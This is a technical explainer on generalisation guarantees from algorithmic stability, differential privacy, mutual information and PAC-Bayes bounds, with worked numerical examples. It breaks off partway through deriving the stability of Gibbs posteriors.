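# Generalisation guarantees for Gibbs posteriors, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics and differentially private training

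## What does it mean for training to be stable, and why does stability limit overfitting?

A machine-learning model overfits when it does well on its training examples and badly on other data. Statistical learning theory studies when this can happen, and one of its tools is algorithmic stability. A training method is stable if swapping one training example for another barely changes what it produces. Such a method cannot fit any single example closely, so its error on the training data is a fair guide to its error on new data. A proof of stability therefore gives a generalisation guarantee, which is a limit on how far the error on new data can exceed the training error. Obtaining this limit does not require setting any test data aside.

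Three randomised training methods have proofs of this kind. A Gibbs posterior is a probability distribution over models that favours low training error, and training consists of drawing one model from it. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is minibatch gradient descent with Gaussian noise added at every step. Differentially private training, usually with an algorithm called DP-SGD, limits each example's influence on each update and then adds noise, so that changing one example barely changes the probability of any outcome.

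### Training error, true error and the gap

The training set S consists of n examples z₁, …, zₙ, each drawn independently from the same unknown distribution D. An example might be a photograph with its correct label. A loss function ℓ(w, z) measures how badly a model w does on an example z, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). For classifiers the usual choice is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The training error of w is its average loss on S. The true error is its expected loss on a fresh example from D, and the generalisation gap is the true error minus the training error. We cannot measure the true error directly because D is unknown. The guarantees below all require the fresh example to come from the same distribution as the training set.

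If we choose a model before seeing the data, the gap between its true error and training error is ordinary sampling error. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) derives from Hoeffding's inequality that, with probability at least 1 − ρ, the true error exceeds the training error by at most √(log(1/ρ)/(2n)). With 10,000 examples and ρ = 0.05, that is 0.012. The derivation fails once the model depends on the data, because training chooses w from many candidates for its low loss on S.

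The classical fix is to require a bound that holds for every candidate at once. With M candidates, log(1/ρ) becomes log(M/ρ). Rodríguez-Gálvez (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, points out that a model with d parameters at 64-bit precision has up to 2^(64d) possible settings, so log M can be as large as 44d. With 10,000 examples, 500 parameters are enough to make the bound exceed 1 and become vacuous, and neural networks have far more parameters than that.

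Stability arguments depend on the training method rather than on the set of candidate models. In these arguments, the method is a map from a data set S to a probability distribution A(S) over models. A training run draws one model W from A(S), with randomness coming from the initial weights, the order of the minibatches or deliberately added noise. A deterministic method is the special case in which A(S) puts all its probability on a single model.

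### Two ways to compare distributions over models

Two data sets are neighbours if they differ in exactly one example. Suppose a learner can return only three models, a, b and c. It returns them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on a data set S, and with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 on a neighbour S′.

The total variation (TV) distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, so it always lies between 0 and 1. Here the event "the learner returns a" has probability 0.5 under one distribution and 0.4 under the other, and no other event has a larger difference, so the TV distance is 0.1. Rodríguez-Gálvez also states the identity that the TV distance equals the smallest probability of disagreement that can be achieved by pairing draws from the two distributions. Here the draws can be paired so that they disagree with probability 0.1.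 When they disagree, a loss between 0 and 1 differs by at most 1, so its expected value differs by at most 0.1 between the two distributions.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the expected logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. In the example it is

0.5·ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.3·ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.2·ln(0.2/0.3) = 0.112 + 0 − 0.081 ≈ 0.030.

Starting from the other distribution gives 0.032, so the order matters, which is why this quantity is a divergence and not a distance. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit. If model a had zero probability under S′, the divergence from S to S′ would be infinite.

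### Uniform stability and the swap argument

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, introduced the notion of uniform stability. They worked with deterministic learners and with deleting an example. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, use a version for randomised learners and for replacing an example, which is the convenient one here. (A replacement is a deletion followed by an insertion, so stability under replacement is at most twice stability under deletion.) A learner is γ-uniformly stable if, for every pair of neighbours S and S′ and every test example z,

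| E ℓ(A(S), z) − E ℓ(A(S′), z) | ≤ γ,

where the expectation E averages over the randomness of the training run and nothing else.

This condition is strict because it must hold for every data set, including those that D would never produce, and for the worst-case test example. But one can prove it from the algorithm alone, without knowing anything about D.

A γ-stable learner has an expected generalisation gap of at most γ. The proof uses a fresh example z′, drawn from D independently of S. For a position i, S⁽ⁱ⁾ is the neighbour of S that has z′ in place of zᵢ.

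1. The example z′ played no part in training on S, so the expected true error is E ℓ(A(S), z′), now averaging over the data as well.
2. Position i contributes E ℓ(A(S), zᵢ) to the expected training error. Since zᵢ and z′ are independent draws from the same distribution, exchanging their names leaves every expectation as it was. The exchange turns S into S⁽ⁱ⁾ and zᵢ into z′, so this contribution equals E ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), z′).
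3. Subtracting, position i contributes E [ℓ(A(S), z′) − ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), z′)] to the expected gap. Both terms have the same test example, and the two training sets are neighbours, so the difference is at most γ. Averaging over the n positions keeps it at most γ.

The argument does not depend on the number of parameters or the shape of the loss surface. It also works under a slightly weaker condition than the definition of stability. The 2026 paper *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* gives a variant in which the stability constant varies with the data set, and the expected gap is at most the average of that constant. A learner can therefore be quite unstable on rare data sets and still have a small expected gap.

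A learner that memorises its training set S shows that the gap between training error and true error can be as large as the theorem allows. Suppose each photograph has one correct label, the two possible labels are equally common, and no photograph is ever drawn twice. The learner stores S as a lookup table, returning the stored label for any photograph in the table and flipping a coin for any other. Its training error is 0 and its true error is 1/2, so the gap is 1/2. Removing a photograph from the table raises the expected loss on it from 0 to 1/2, so γ is also 1/2.

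Now take a learner that ignores S and always returns a classifier that answers "cat" to everything. Here γ = 0 and the expected gap is 0, but the true error is still 1/2, so on new photographs it is no better than the memoriser. A small gap means only that the training error is close to the true error. A good model also needs a low training error, and lowering it tends to widen the gap, because the learner has to depend on S to fit it.

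### Why randomness helps

Bousquet and Elisseeff noticed that a deterministic learner that learns anything at all has no useful γ under the 0-1 loss. Its classifier's loss on a test example is either 0 or 1, so the largest change in that loss from replacing a training example is also either 0 or 1. If the largest change is 0, the learner returns the same classifier whatever the data, and if it is 1, the bound is vacuous.

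They avoided this problem by scoring the classifier's real-valued output with a continuous loss, and they studied methods, such as support vector machines, that penalise complex models with strength λ. For these methods, γ is of order 1/(λn). They also remarked that a method that simply minimises training error is not stable in this sense, and that a stable learner has to accept some extra training errors.

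Randomising the learner can also make it stable. A single deterministic classifier's loss on an example is either 0 or 1, but the expected loss over many runs of a randomised learner can take any value in between, so it can shift by, for example, 0.01 when a training example changes. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent already picks its examples at random, and each step has only a 1/n chance of using the one that changed. Hardt and colleagues use this to prove that, for convex, smooth losses whose gradients have length at most L, γ is at most 2L²/n times the sum of the step sizes, so training for fewer steps guarantees more stability.

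Gaussian noise has a stronger effect because it makes the learner's output distributions on S and S′ overlap. If a deterministic learner returns different models on S and S′, its two output distributions have a TV distance of 1 and an infinite KL divergence, however similar the models are. With enough noise added to the weights, the two distributions nearly coincide and both quantities become small. Drawing from a Gibbs posterior, running SGLD and training with differential privacy all rely on this effect. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that, under differential privacy, the probability of any outcome, taken over the algorithm's noise, hardly changes when one element of the data changes.

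The effect of noise depends on where it is added. The memoriser guesses at random only for photographs outside its table, so the noise does not hide which photographs are inside.

### On average, with high probability, or for the model in hand

The swap argument bounds an average over all data sets and training runs, but anyone who trains a model has only one of each. Papers on generalisation contain three kinds of statement that are easy to confuse, and Rodríguez-Gálvez sorts them by how specific they are.

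- An average guarantee limits the expected gap, taken over data sets and runs together.
- A high-probability guarantee limits the gap for all but a fraction ρ of data sets, but still averages over the runs on each data set. PAC-Bayes bounds, which use the KL divergence from a distribution fixed in advance, usually have this form.
- A single-draw guarantee limits the gap of the particular model W that a run produced, except with probability ρ over the data set and the run together. Hellström and Durisi (2020), in *Generalization Bounds via Information Density and Conditional Information Density*, single this out as the relevant kind when one draws one model and wants a bound for that model.

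A learner can combine the two extremes. With probability 0.02 it memorises S, and otherwise it returns the classifier that always answers "cat". Only the memorising runs depend on the data, so γ = 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.01, and the expected gap is 0.01. On nearly every data set of 10,000 photographs, the gap averaged over runs is also close to 0.01, give or take about 0.005 of sampling error. But one run in fifty produces a lookup table with a gap of 1/2, so no single-draw guarantee with ρ below 2% can bound the gap below 1/2, even though γ is only 0.01.

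Moving from the average over data sets to nearly every data set also has a price. The bound that Bousquet and Elisseeff proved in 2002 is of order γ√(n·log(1/ρ)) + √(log(1/ρ)/n). The second term is plain sampling error, which even the constant classifier has. The first is a factor √n worse than the average guarantee. If γ shrinks like 1/√n, a common case, the average guarantee improves with more data while this term stays put. Feldman and Vondrák, and later Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, whittled it down to γ·log n·log(1/ρ) by 2020, and in August 2026 Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, removed the factor log n, leaving

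gap ≲ γ·log(1/ρ) + √(log(1/ρ)/n).

The same month, *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* (Dewasurendra, 2026) constructed a γ-stable learner with a bounded loss whose gap reaches this size, up to a constant factor, with probability at least ρ. So no bound that uses only γ and the range of the loss can have a better rate. The construction is designed as a worst case, and its number of features typically grows exponentially in n. An analysis that uses more properties of a particular training method may still give a better bound.

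The hidden constants are large. With the constants written out, for γ = 0.01, n = 10,000 and ρ = 0.05, the 2002 bound limits the gap to 2.5 and the 2026 bound limits it to 2.8. Both are useless for a loss that never exceeds 1. For γ = 0.001 and n = 1,000,000, the 2002 bound still gives about 2.4, while the 2026 bound gives 0.28.

These theorems concern deterministic learners, but they extend to a randomised learner's gap averaged over runs, because the expected loss over runs is a fixed function of the data set. They do not extend to the gap of a single run. Yuan and Li (2022), in *Boosting the Confidence of Generalization for L₂-Stable Randomized Learning Algorithms*, observe that the best known bound holding jointly over data and algorithm relies on stability that itself holds with high probability, a stronger condition than stability on average. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, in *Algorithmic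 Stability I* (November 2026), get part of the way by assuming a stronger, mean-square form of stability and controlling the root mean square of the gap over the random seeds, for nearly every data set. For the hybrid learner, that root mean square is about 0.07, seven times the mean, so it at least partly reflects the rare bad runs.

Much of the literature on the three noisy methods considers only averages over the noise. For example, *Generalization Bounds of SGLD for Non-convex Learning* (Mou et al., 2017) applies the randomised definition of uniform stability to SGLD and takes the expectation over the algorithm's randomness throughout. Its bounds therefore describe the average result of many SGLD runs, and the one set of weights that is saved and deployed could be worse than that average.

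## Which stability conditions are there, and which imply which?

Uniform stability depends on both the learner and the loss. The same learner can be stable for one loss and unstable for another computed from the same model, so a proof of uniform stability limits the generalisation gap only for the loss it covers. TV stability, differential privacy, bounded mutual information and uniform generalisation are conditions on the learner alone, so each limits the expected gap for every loss with values between 0 and 1.

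### Four conditions that mention no loss

A learner is TV-stable with constant τ if the TV distance between A(S) and A(S′) is at most τ for every pair of neighbours. This is equivalent to uniform stability with γ = τ for every loss between 0 and 1. TV stability implies uniform stability because the expected value of such a loss changes by at most the TV distance. Conversely, if O is the event whose probability differs most between A(S) and A(S′), the expected value of the loss that is 1 when the model lies in O and 0 otherwise changes by exactly the TV distance.

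Differential privacy (DP) comes from research on publishing statistics about people without exposing any one person's record. A learner is (ε,δ)-DP if, for every pair of neighbours S and S′ and every set O of models,

P(A(S) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · P(A(S′) ∈ O) + δ.

If δ = 0, the learner is ε-DP, or purely private. The factor e^ε matters most for rare events. If O has probability 10⁻⁶ under S′, its probability under S is at most e^ε · 10⁻⁶ + δ. Setting ε = 0 leaves TV stability with τ = δ. The hybrid learner from the previous section, which memorises S with probability 0.02 and otherwise always answers "cat", is (0, 0.02)-DP, so a privacy guarantee with a large δ gives little protection.

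TV stability and DP must hold for every data set. Mutual information and uniform generalisation depend on the distribution D that the examples come from. Let P_W be the distribution of the model averaged over data sets. The mutual information between the training set and the model is

I(S;W) = E KL(A(S) ‖ P_W),

with the expectation over S. It is also the KL divergence between the joint distribution of S and W and the distribution that would hold if they were independent. It is zero only if the learner ignores its data. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, call a learner stable if I(S;W) is below a fixed number.

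The condition called uniform generalisation is due to Alabdulmohsin (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability and Uniform Generalization*. After training, pick one example Z at random from S, and let

J = TV distance between the joint distribution of (Z, W) and the product of their separate distributions.

Equivalently, J is the TV distance between D and the conditional distribution of Z given W = w, averaged over w. These are the distributions an observer who knows D would assign to Z before and after seeing the model. The memoriser, whose lookup table lists its training photographs, has J = 1, and the learner that always answers "cat" has J = 0. Alabdulmohsin's definition requires the worst-case J over all D to go to zero as n grows.

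J can be small even if the learner adds no noise. Suppose each example is one toss of a fair coin and the learner returns the fraction of heads. This learner is deterministic, and replacing a head with a tail changes its output, so the TV distance between its outputs on these neighbouring datasets is 1. Alabdulmohsin calculates that J is about 1/√(2πn), which is 0.004 for 10,000 tosses. Knowing one toss barely changes the distribution of the output, because the other 9,999 are random.

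### Small J is equivalent to a small gap for every loss

Alabdulmohsin's main theorem is that J equals the largest expected gap over all losses between 0 and 1 that depend on the data only through the model. The proof uses only the definition of TV distance.

1. Given W = w, a randomly chosen training example follows the conditional distribution of Z given w, so the expected training error is the average loss of w under that distribution.
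2. The true error of w is its average loss under D.
3. Both are averages of one function with values in [0,1], so they differ by at most the TV distance between the two distributions. Averaging over w gives J.

The other direction uses the loss that is 0 on examples more probable given w than under D, and 1 on all others. For each w, the true error minus the training error then equals the TV distance, so the expected gap for this loss is J.

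The theorem shows that stability is necessary as well as sufficient, since a learner with a small expected gap for every loss must have a small J. But someone who only wants an accurate classifier does not need a small gap for every loss. The loss in the second half of the proof in effect tests whether an example was probably in the training set, and a learner can have a large gap for that loss and still have a small gap in accuracy.

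J also never increases under post-processing, which is any further computation on the model that does not use the training data again. Alabdulmohsin's examples are pruning small weights and reducing the number of support vectors. Adding noise to the training examples before learning also lowers J. Neither step necessarily improves the true error, because the training error can rise by more than the generalisation gap shrinks.

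### What differential privacy implies, with constants

The simplest constant comes from writing an expected loss as an average of event probabilities. The expected loss of A(S) on z is the integral, over thresholds t from 0 to 1, of the probability that the loss exceeds t. DP limits each of these probabilities, so the expected loss under S is at most e^ε times the expected loss under S′, plus δ. Since the expected loss is at most 1, the learner is uniformly stable with

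γ ≤ e^ε − 1 + δ.

Feldman and Vondrák (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, use this constant with δ = 0.

It is possible to do better by also applying the DP inequality to the complement of the event. Let p and q be the probabilities of O under S and S′. Applied to O, the inequality gives p − e^ε·q ≤ δ. Applied to the complement with the roles of S and S′ exchanged, it gives 1 − q ≤ e^ε(1 − p) + δ, or e^ε·p − q ≤ e^ε − 1 + δ. Adding the two and dividing by e^ε + 1 gives

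p − q ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1).

This holds for every event, so it limits the TV distance, and with it γ for every loss.

TV stability in turn implies uniform generalisation with J ≤ τ. The distribution of W given one training example is the average of A(S) over the remaining examples. Changing that example moves each A(S) by at most τ in TV distance, so it moves the average by at most τ. *Uniform Generalization, Concentration, and Adaptive Learning* (Alabdulmohsin, 2016) uses this argument to derive J ≤ (e^ε − 1 + δ)/2. The formula is correct for δ = 0, but its δ term is too small by a factor of two. For example, a learner that publishes one training example chosen at random is (0, 1/n)-DP, and its J is 1/n if no example ever repeats, but the formula gives a bound of 1/(2n). The derivation counts δ once when summing over all outputs, but δ enters twice, once for the outputs that S makes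 more likely and once for those that S′ makes more likely. The correct bound is therefore (e^ε − 1)/2 + δ.

With δ = 0, the three constants compare as follows.

| ε | e^ε − 1 | (e^ε − 1)/2 | (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.053 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 1.72 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 2,980 | 1,490 | 0.9993 |

For small ε, the sharper form is close to ε/2. At ε = 1 it is the only one of the three that is useful for a classifier with two balanced classes, and at ε = 8 none of them is.

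A tighter proof would not remove the failure at ε = 8, because an 8-DP learner can memorise almost its whole training set. A noisy version of the memoriser does this. For each photograph in S it stores the correct label with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the wrong one otherwise, and for every other photograph it stores a fair coin flip. Replacing one photograph changes the distribution of two entries in the table, and the probability of any particular table changes by a factor of at most e^ε, so this learner is ε-DP on correctly labelled photographs. Its expected gap is half the value in the last column. At ε = 8 its training error is about 0.0003 and its true error is about 1/2. A particular private learner may generalise much better than this, but knowing ε alone is not enough to prove it.

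The sample size n does not appear in any of these constants. If ε stays fixed while n grows, the guarantee does not improve.

### Mutual information and PAC-Bayes

Xu and Raginsky's bound applies to losses that are σ-subgaussian, which means that their fluctuations are no heavier-tailed than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. It states that

| expected gap | ≤ √(2σ²·I(S;W)/n).

A loss between 0 and 1 is always subgaussian with σ = 1/2, which gives √(I(S;W)/(2n)).

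The proof rests on an inequality that also gives the PAC-Bayes bounds. For any distributions P and Q over the same set and any function f,

E_P f ≤ KL(P ‖ Q) + log E_Q e^f.

The inequality holds because the right side minus the left side equals KL(P ‖ Q_f), which is never negative, where Q_f is Q reweighted in proportion to e^f. It lets us bound an expectation under P, where the model depends on the data, using an expectation under Q, where it does not, by adding KL(P ‖ Q).

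For the mutual-information bound, P is the joint distribution of S and W, and Q is the distribution in which they are independent. Their KL divergence is I(S;W). Take f to be λ times the gap, for some number λ > 0. Under Q the model has nothing to do with the data, so the gap is an average of n independent terms with mean zero, and Hoeffding's lemma gives log E_Q e^f ≤ λ²/(8n). Dividing by λ,

expected gap ≤ I(S;W)/λ + λ/(8n),

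and the best choice, λ = √(8n·I(S;W)), gives √(I(S;W)/(2n)).

A PAC-Bayes bound applies the same inequality to one data set at a time. For each data set, P can be any distribution over models, and Q is the prior π, a distribution over models fixed before seeing any data.

1. Take f(w) to be n times the KL divergence between two biased coins, one with the training error of w as its bias and the other with the true error.
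2. For a model fixed in advance, the expected value of e^f over data sets is at most 2√n. This is a standard calculation with binomial probabilities.
3. Averaging over π leaves this limit unchanged. By Markov's inequality, the average of e^f over π exceeds 2√n/ρ on at most a fraction ρ of data sets.
4. On all other data sets the inequality holds for every P simultaneously, including a P chosen after seeing S. Pinsker's inequality, which says that a KL divergence is at least twice the squared TV distance, converts f into a statement about the gap.

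With probability at least 1 − ρ over the data, for every distribution P over models,

gap averaged over P ≤ √( (KL(P ‖ π) + log(2√n/ρ)) / (2n) ).

With n = 10,000, a KL divergence of 100 and ρ = 0.05, the right side is 0.074, compared with 0.071 for the mutual-information bound with I(S;W) = 100. The first bound is slightly larger because it holds for nearly every data set rather than only on average over data sets.

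The mutual-information and PAC-Bayes bounds are closely linked, because the average of KL(A(S) ‖ π) over data sets is I(S;W) + KL(P_W ‖ π). I(S;W) is therefore the smallest average KL divergence over all priors. Computing it requires P_W, which depends on the unknown D, whereas the PAC-Bayes bound needs only a prior we can write down.

Mutual information also covers the classical bound for a finite set of candidates. A learner that can return only k different models has I(S;W) ≤ log k, as Xu and Raginsky point out, so its expected gap is at most √(log k/(2n)). A related bound applies when the examples can take only m different values. In *On the Generalization Error of Differentially Private Algorithms via Typicality*, Liu, Shiu and colleagues (2026) note that there are then at most (n + 1)^(m−1) distinct data sets, if order does not matter, so I(S;W) ≤ (m − 1)·log(n + 1) for any learner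 that ignores the order of its examples. They then lower the bound for private learners. The bound is excellent for coin tosses, where m is 2, but weak for photographs, where m is astronomically large.

Small mutual information implies small J. Because the examples are independent, the information that W carries about each one separately adds up to at most I(S;W), so the average per example is at most I(S;W)/n. Pinsker's inequality then gives J ≤ √(I(S;W)/(2n)), as Alabdulmohsin showed in 2016. For a bounded loss, J is therefore at least as tight as the mutual-information bound. The coin example shows how much each step loosens the bound. With 10,000 tosses, J is 0.0040. The mutual information between all the tosses and the fraction of heads is about 5.3, which gives a bound of 0.016. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019) replaces I(S;W) with the information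 between the model and a single example, which is about 1/(2n) here and gives a bound of 0.005.

Pure DP implies bounded mutual information. Liu and colleagues quote the fact that, for an ε-DP learner, the KL divergence between the output distributions on two neighbours is at most ε·tanh(ε/2), where tanh(ε/2) is another way to write (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). For independent examples, I(S;W) is at most the sum over positions of the information between W and one example when the others are known. Each term in the sum is at most this KL divergence, so

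I(S;W) ≤ n·ε·tanh(ε/2),

and the expected gap is at most √(ε·tanh(ε/2)/2). For small ε this is close to ε/2 again. At ε = 1 it is 0.48, slightly worse than the 0.46 from TV stability, and at ε = 8 it is 2.

### Where the converses fail

None of the implications from one condition to a weaker one can be reversed. Four small learners are enough to show it.

The first algorithm returns an ordinary model but hides the whole training set in the low-order digits of its weights. *A necessary and sufficient stability notion for adaptive generalization* (Ligett and Shenfeld, 2020) describes this possibility to explain why an ordinary guarantee is not preserved under further analysis of the output. The hidden digits barely affect the predictions, so γ can be tiny for any ordinary loss, while J and the TV distance between neighbours are both 1.

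The second learner publishes one random training example. It is TV-stable with τ = 1/n, but it is not (ε,δ)-DP for any δ below 1/n, however large ε is, because a neighbouring dataset that lacks the published example could not have produced it. If the examples come from a continuous distribution, I(S;W) is infinite. So (ε,δ)-DP with a positive δ does not by itself limit mutual information, even though it limits J.

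The third learner receives n bits and returns their parity, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. Ligett and Shenfeld use it to separate two of the conditions they compare. Flipping one bit always flips the parity, so the TV distance between neighbours is 1. But the parity of many bits carries almost no information about any one of them. If the bits are independent, J is at most about 0.4/n whatever the probability of a one, and I(S;W) is at most log 2.

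The fourth is the learner that returns the fraction of heads. It is as unstable in TV distance as the parity learner, but its J is small.

| Condition | Implies | Why the converse fails |
|---|---|---|
| (ε,δ)-DP | TV stability with τ = (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1) | Publishing one random example: τ = 1/n, but no DP with δ < 1/n |
| TV stability τ | uniform stability γ = τ for every loss | For a single loss, data hidden in low-order digits: γ near 0, τ = 1 |
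| TV stability τ | uniform generalisation, J ≤ τ | Parity: J ≤ about 0.4/n, τ = 1 |
| ε-DP (δ = 0) | I(S;W) ≤ n·ε·tanh(ε/2) | Parity: I(S;W) ≤ log 2, no useful DP |
| I(S;W) | J ≤ √(I(S;W)/(2n)) | Publishing one random example: J = 1/n, I(S;W) infinite |
| Uniform generalisation J | expected gap ≤ J for every loss | None: the two are equivalent |

Uniform stability for one loss and uniform generalisation do not imply each other. The learner that hides its data has a small γ but a large J. The parity learner has a small J, but its γ is 1 for the loss that equals the parity.

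### Which conditions control a single run

The expected gap can be zero even when the gap in every run is large. Alabdulmohsin's 2016 paper gives an example based on the memoriser. Before each run the learner flips a coin. On heads it stores the correct label for every training photograph, and on tails the wrong one. Unseen photographs get random labels. The true error is always 1/2 and the training error is either 0 or 1, so the gap in each run is +1/2 or −1/2 and the expected gap is 0. The learner is even uniformly stable with γ = 0 for the 0-1 loss, because its expected loss, averaged over the coin, is 1/2 on every photograph, but its J is 1.

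If J is small, this cannot happen. Alabdulmohsin proves that, for any loss between 0 and 1, the probability over the data and the run together satisfies

P(|gap| ≥ t) ≤ (5/(2t))·(J + 0.3/√n).

Suppose that for some loss the gap often exceeded t in absolute value. One could then attach a label to the model recording whether the training error was far too low, far too high or neither. The label has only three values, so it adds little information about any single example, and J for the model and label together stays small. But one could use the label to define a new loss that equals the old one when the training error was far too high, reverses it when the training error was far too low, and is 0 otherwise. This new loss has a large expected gap, which contradicts the small J.

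This bound is weak when the failure probability ρ is small, because t must be of order J/ρ. With J = 0.01, n = 10,000 and ρ = 0.05, the bound allows a gap of 0.65. A better proof cannot remove the factor 1/ρ, because a learner that publishes a fraction t of its training set with probability ρ, and nothing otherwise, has J = tρ. For the loss that is 1 on the published examples and 0 elsewhere, its gap is t in absolute value with probability exactly ρ.

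Mutual information has the same weakness in a milder form. Xu and Raginsky prove that, except with probability ρ over the data and the run, the absolute gap is at most

√( (2/n)·(I(S;W)/ρ + log(2/ρ)) )

for losses between 0 and 1. With I(S;W) = 100, n = 10,000 and ρ = 0.05 this is 0.63, nine times the bound on the expected gap. The division by ρ comes from a thought experiment known as the monitor technique. Imagine running the learner on 1/ρ independent data sets and keeping the model with the largest gap. If a single run had a gap above t with probability ρ, the worst of these runs would usually have one, so the expected gap of the selected model would be of order t. But the information in all the models together is only 1/ρ times that in one, plus a logarithmic term for the choice of run, and the bound on the expected gap limits t.

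Uniform generalisation uses J, the average over models w of how far seeing w shifts the observer's belief about a training example. Ligett and Shenfeld repair uniform generalisation by replacing this average with a tail condition, local statistical stability, which requires large shifts to be improbable. Local statistical stability follows from DP and implies a small generalisation gap with high probability, even when an analyst chooses each new question after seeing the answers to earlier ones. Ligett and Shenfeld show that, under such adaptive questioning, it is also necessary for the answers to be accurate on both the sample and the distribution.

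For uniform stability, the general high-probability bounds depend on ρ only through log(1/ρ). The previous section gave their rates, from Bousquet and Elisseeff's to the one with no factor log n. Feldman and Vondrák's 2018 paper made the first real improvement, proving a gap of at most

8·√( (2γ + 1/n)·log(8/ρ) )

with probability 1 − ρ. They adapted the monitor technique, picking the run with the largest gap by a differentially private method so that the selection is itself stable. They then replaced the square root of γ with γ itself, at the cost of logarithmic factors in n, in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (2019).

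Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, found a shorter proof that does not use privacy. They write n times the gap as a sum of n terms, one for each training example, up to an error of 2γn. Each term has mean zero over its own example and changes by at most 2γ when any other example changes. They split the examples into halves, quarters and so on. At each of the log₂n levels, the terms within a block are independent once the examples outside it are fixed, and the level contributes about nγ·log(1/ρ). Summing over the levels gives the log n factor in their bound. Before Dewasurendra's construction, the best lower bound for learners with a bounded loss came from *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2020). It was of order γ + 1/√n and held only with constant probability.

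The 2018 paper also bounds the mean square of the gap by 16γ² + 2/n. This is often the most useful of these results in practice. For γ = 0.01, n = 10,000 and ρ = 0.05, the 2002 and 2026 bounds are both vacuous, but this one limits the root mean square to 0.042, so by Chebyshev's inequality the gap exceeds 0.19 with probability at most 5%. With γ = 0.001 and n = 1,000,000, the same argument gives 0.019, compared with 0.28 from the 2026 bound. A bound that depends logarithmically on ρ is better when ρ is very small. If γ is 0.0001, n is 1,000,000 and ρ is one in a million, the 2026 bound gives 0.14, while Chebyshev's inequality gives nothing useful.

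Like the bounds in the previous section, these bounds cover a single run of a randomised learner only if the learner is uniformly stable for nearly every setting of its random bits. A learner that is stable only because of its noise does not meet this condition.

Pure DP controls the individual run directly. Any data set can be turned into any other by n replacements, so an ε-DP learner gives every event a probability at most e^(nε) times its probability under some fixed data set s₀. A model drawn from A(s₀) has nothing to do with S, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its gap on S exceeds t to e^(−2nt²). Multiplying the two,

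P(gap ≥ t) ≤ e^(nε − 2nt²),

so, except with probability ρ, the gap is at most √(ε/2 + log(1/ρ)/(2n)). Liu and colleagues use a more general inequality of this form, in which a quantity called maximal leakage takes the place of nε. The failure probability now costs almost nothing: with ε = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.072 for ρ = 0.05 and 0.073 for ρ = 0.001. The loss is in ε, since √(ε/2) is much larger than the ε/2 that holds on average. The transfer theorem, a result about private algorithms that comes up again with private training, brings the high-probability bound back to order ε and also allows a small positive δ.

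## Why is a model drawn from a Gibbs posterior stable?

Of the three noisy methods, the Gibbs posterior is the easiest to analyse, because its stability can be read off its formula. Fix a prior π over models before seeing the data, and write L_S(w) for the training error of model w on the training set S. The Gibbs posterior with inverse temperature β gives w the probability (or density)

P_S(w) = π(w)·e^(−β·L_S(w)) / V(S), where V(S) = E_π e^(−β·L_S(w)).

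The normalising constant V(S) makes the probabilities add up to 1. It depends on the data but is the same for every model. The formula comes from statistical mechanics, where a system at temperature 1/β occupies a state with probability proportional to e^(−β × energy). If the loss is the negative log-likelihood −log p(z | w) and β = n, then P_S is the ordinary Bayesian posterior.

### A trade-off between training error and distance from the prior

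Among all distributions P over models, the Gibbs posterior is the one that minimises

E_P L_S(w) + KL(P ‖ π)/β.

To prove this, split log(P/π) into log(P/P_S) + log(P_S/π). By the formula, the second part is −β·L_S(w) − log V(S). Averaging over P and rearranging gives

E_P L_S(w) + KL(P ‖ π)/β = KL(P ‖ P_S)/β − log V(S)/β.

Only the first term on the right depends on P, and it is zero exactly when P = P_S.

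Xu and Raginsky derive the same learner from their mutual-information bound, which motivates minimising the training error plus I(S;W)/β. The learner cannot compute I(S;W), so they replace it with an upper bound, the average KL divergence from a prior. The Gibbs posterior minimises the resulting objective.

Take three models a, b and c with training errors 0.10, 0.20 and 0.50 and equal prior probabilities.

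| β | P(a) | P(b) | P(c) | Average training error | KL from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.267 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.388 | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.239 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 0.721 | 0.265 | 0.013 | 0.132 | 0.454 |
| 100 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | about 0 | 0.100 | 1.098 |

At β = 0 the learner ignores the data, and at β = 100 it almost always returns the model with the lowest training error. At β = 10 the quantity being minimised is 0.132 + 0.454/10 = 0.177 for the Gibbs posterior, compared with 0.210 for always returning model a and 0.267 for drawing from the prior.

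### From the formula to a stability constant

Suppose the loss lies in [0,1], and let S′ be a neighbour of S.

1. Replacing one example changes the training error of every model by at most 1/n, so it changes the exponent −β·L_S(w) by at most β/n.
2. V(S) is an average of the exponential weights. Each weight changes by a factor of at most e^(β/n), so V(S) does too. The log-density therefore changes by at most 2β/n, and the draw is (2β/n, 0)-DP.
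3. The change in log V(S) is the same for every model. The log-ratio R(w) = log(P_S(w)/P_S′(w)) therefore lies in an interval of length 2β/n.
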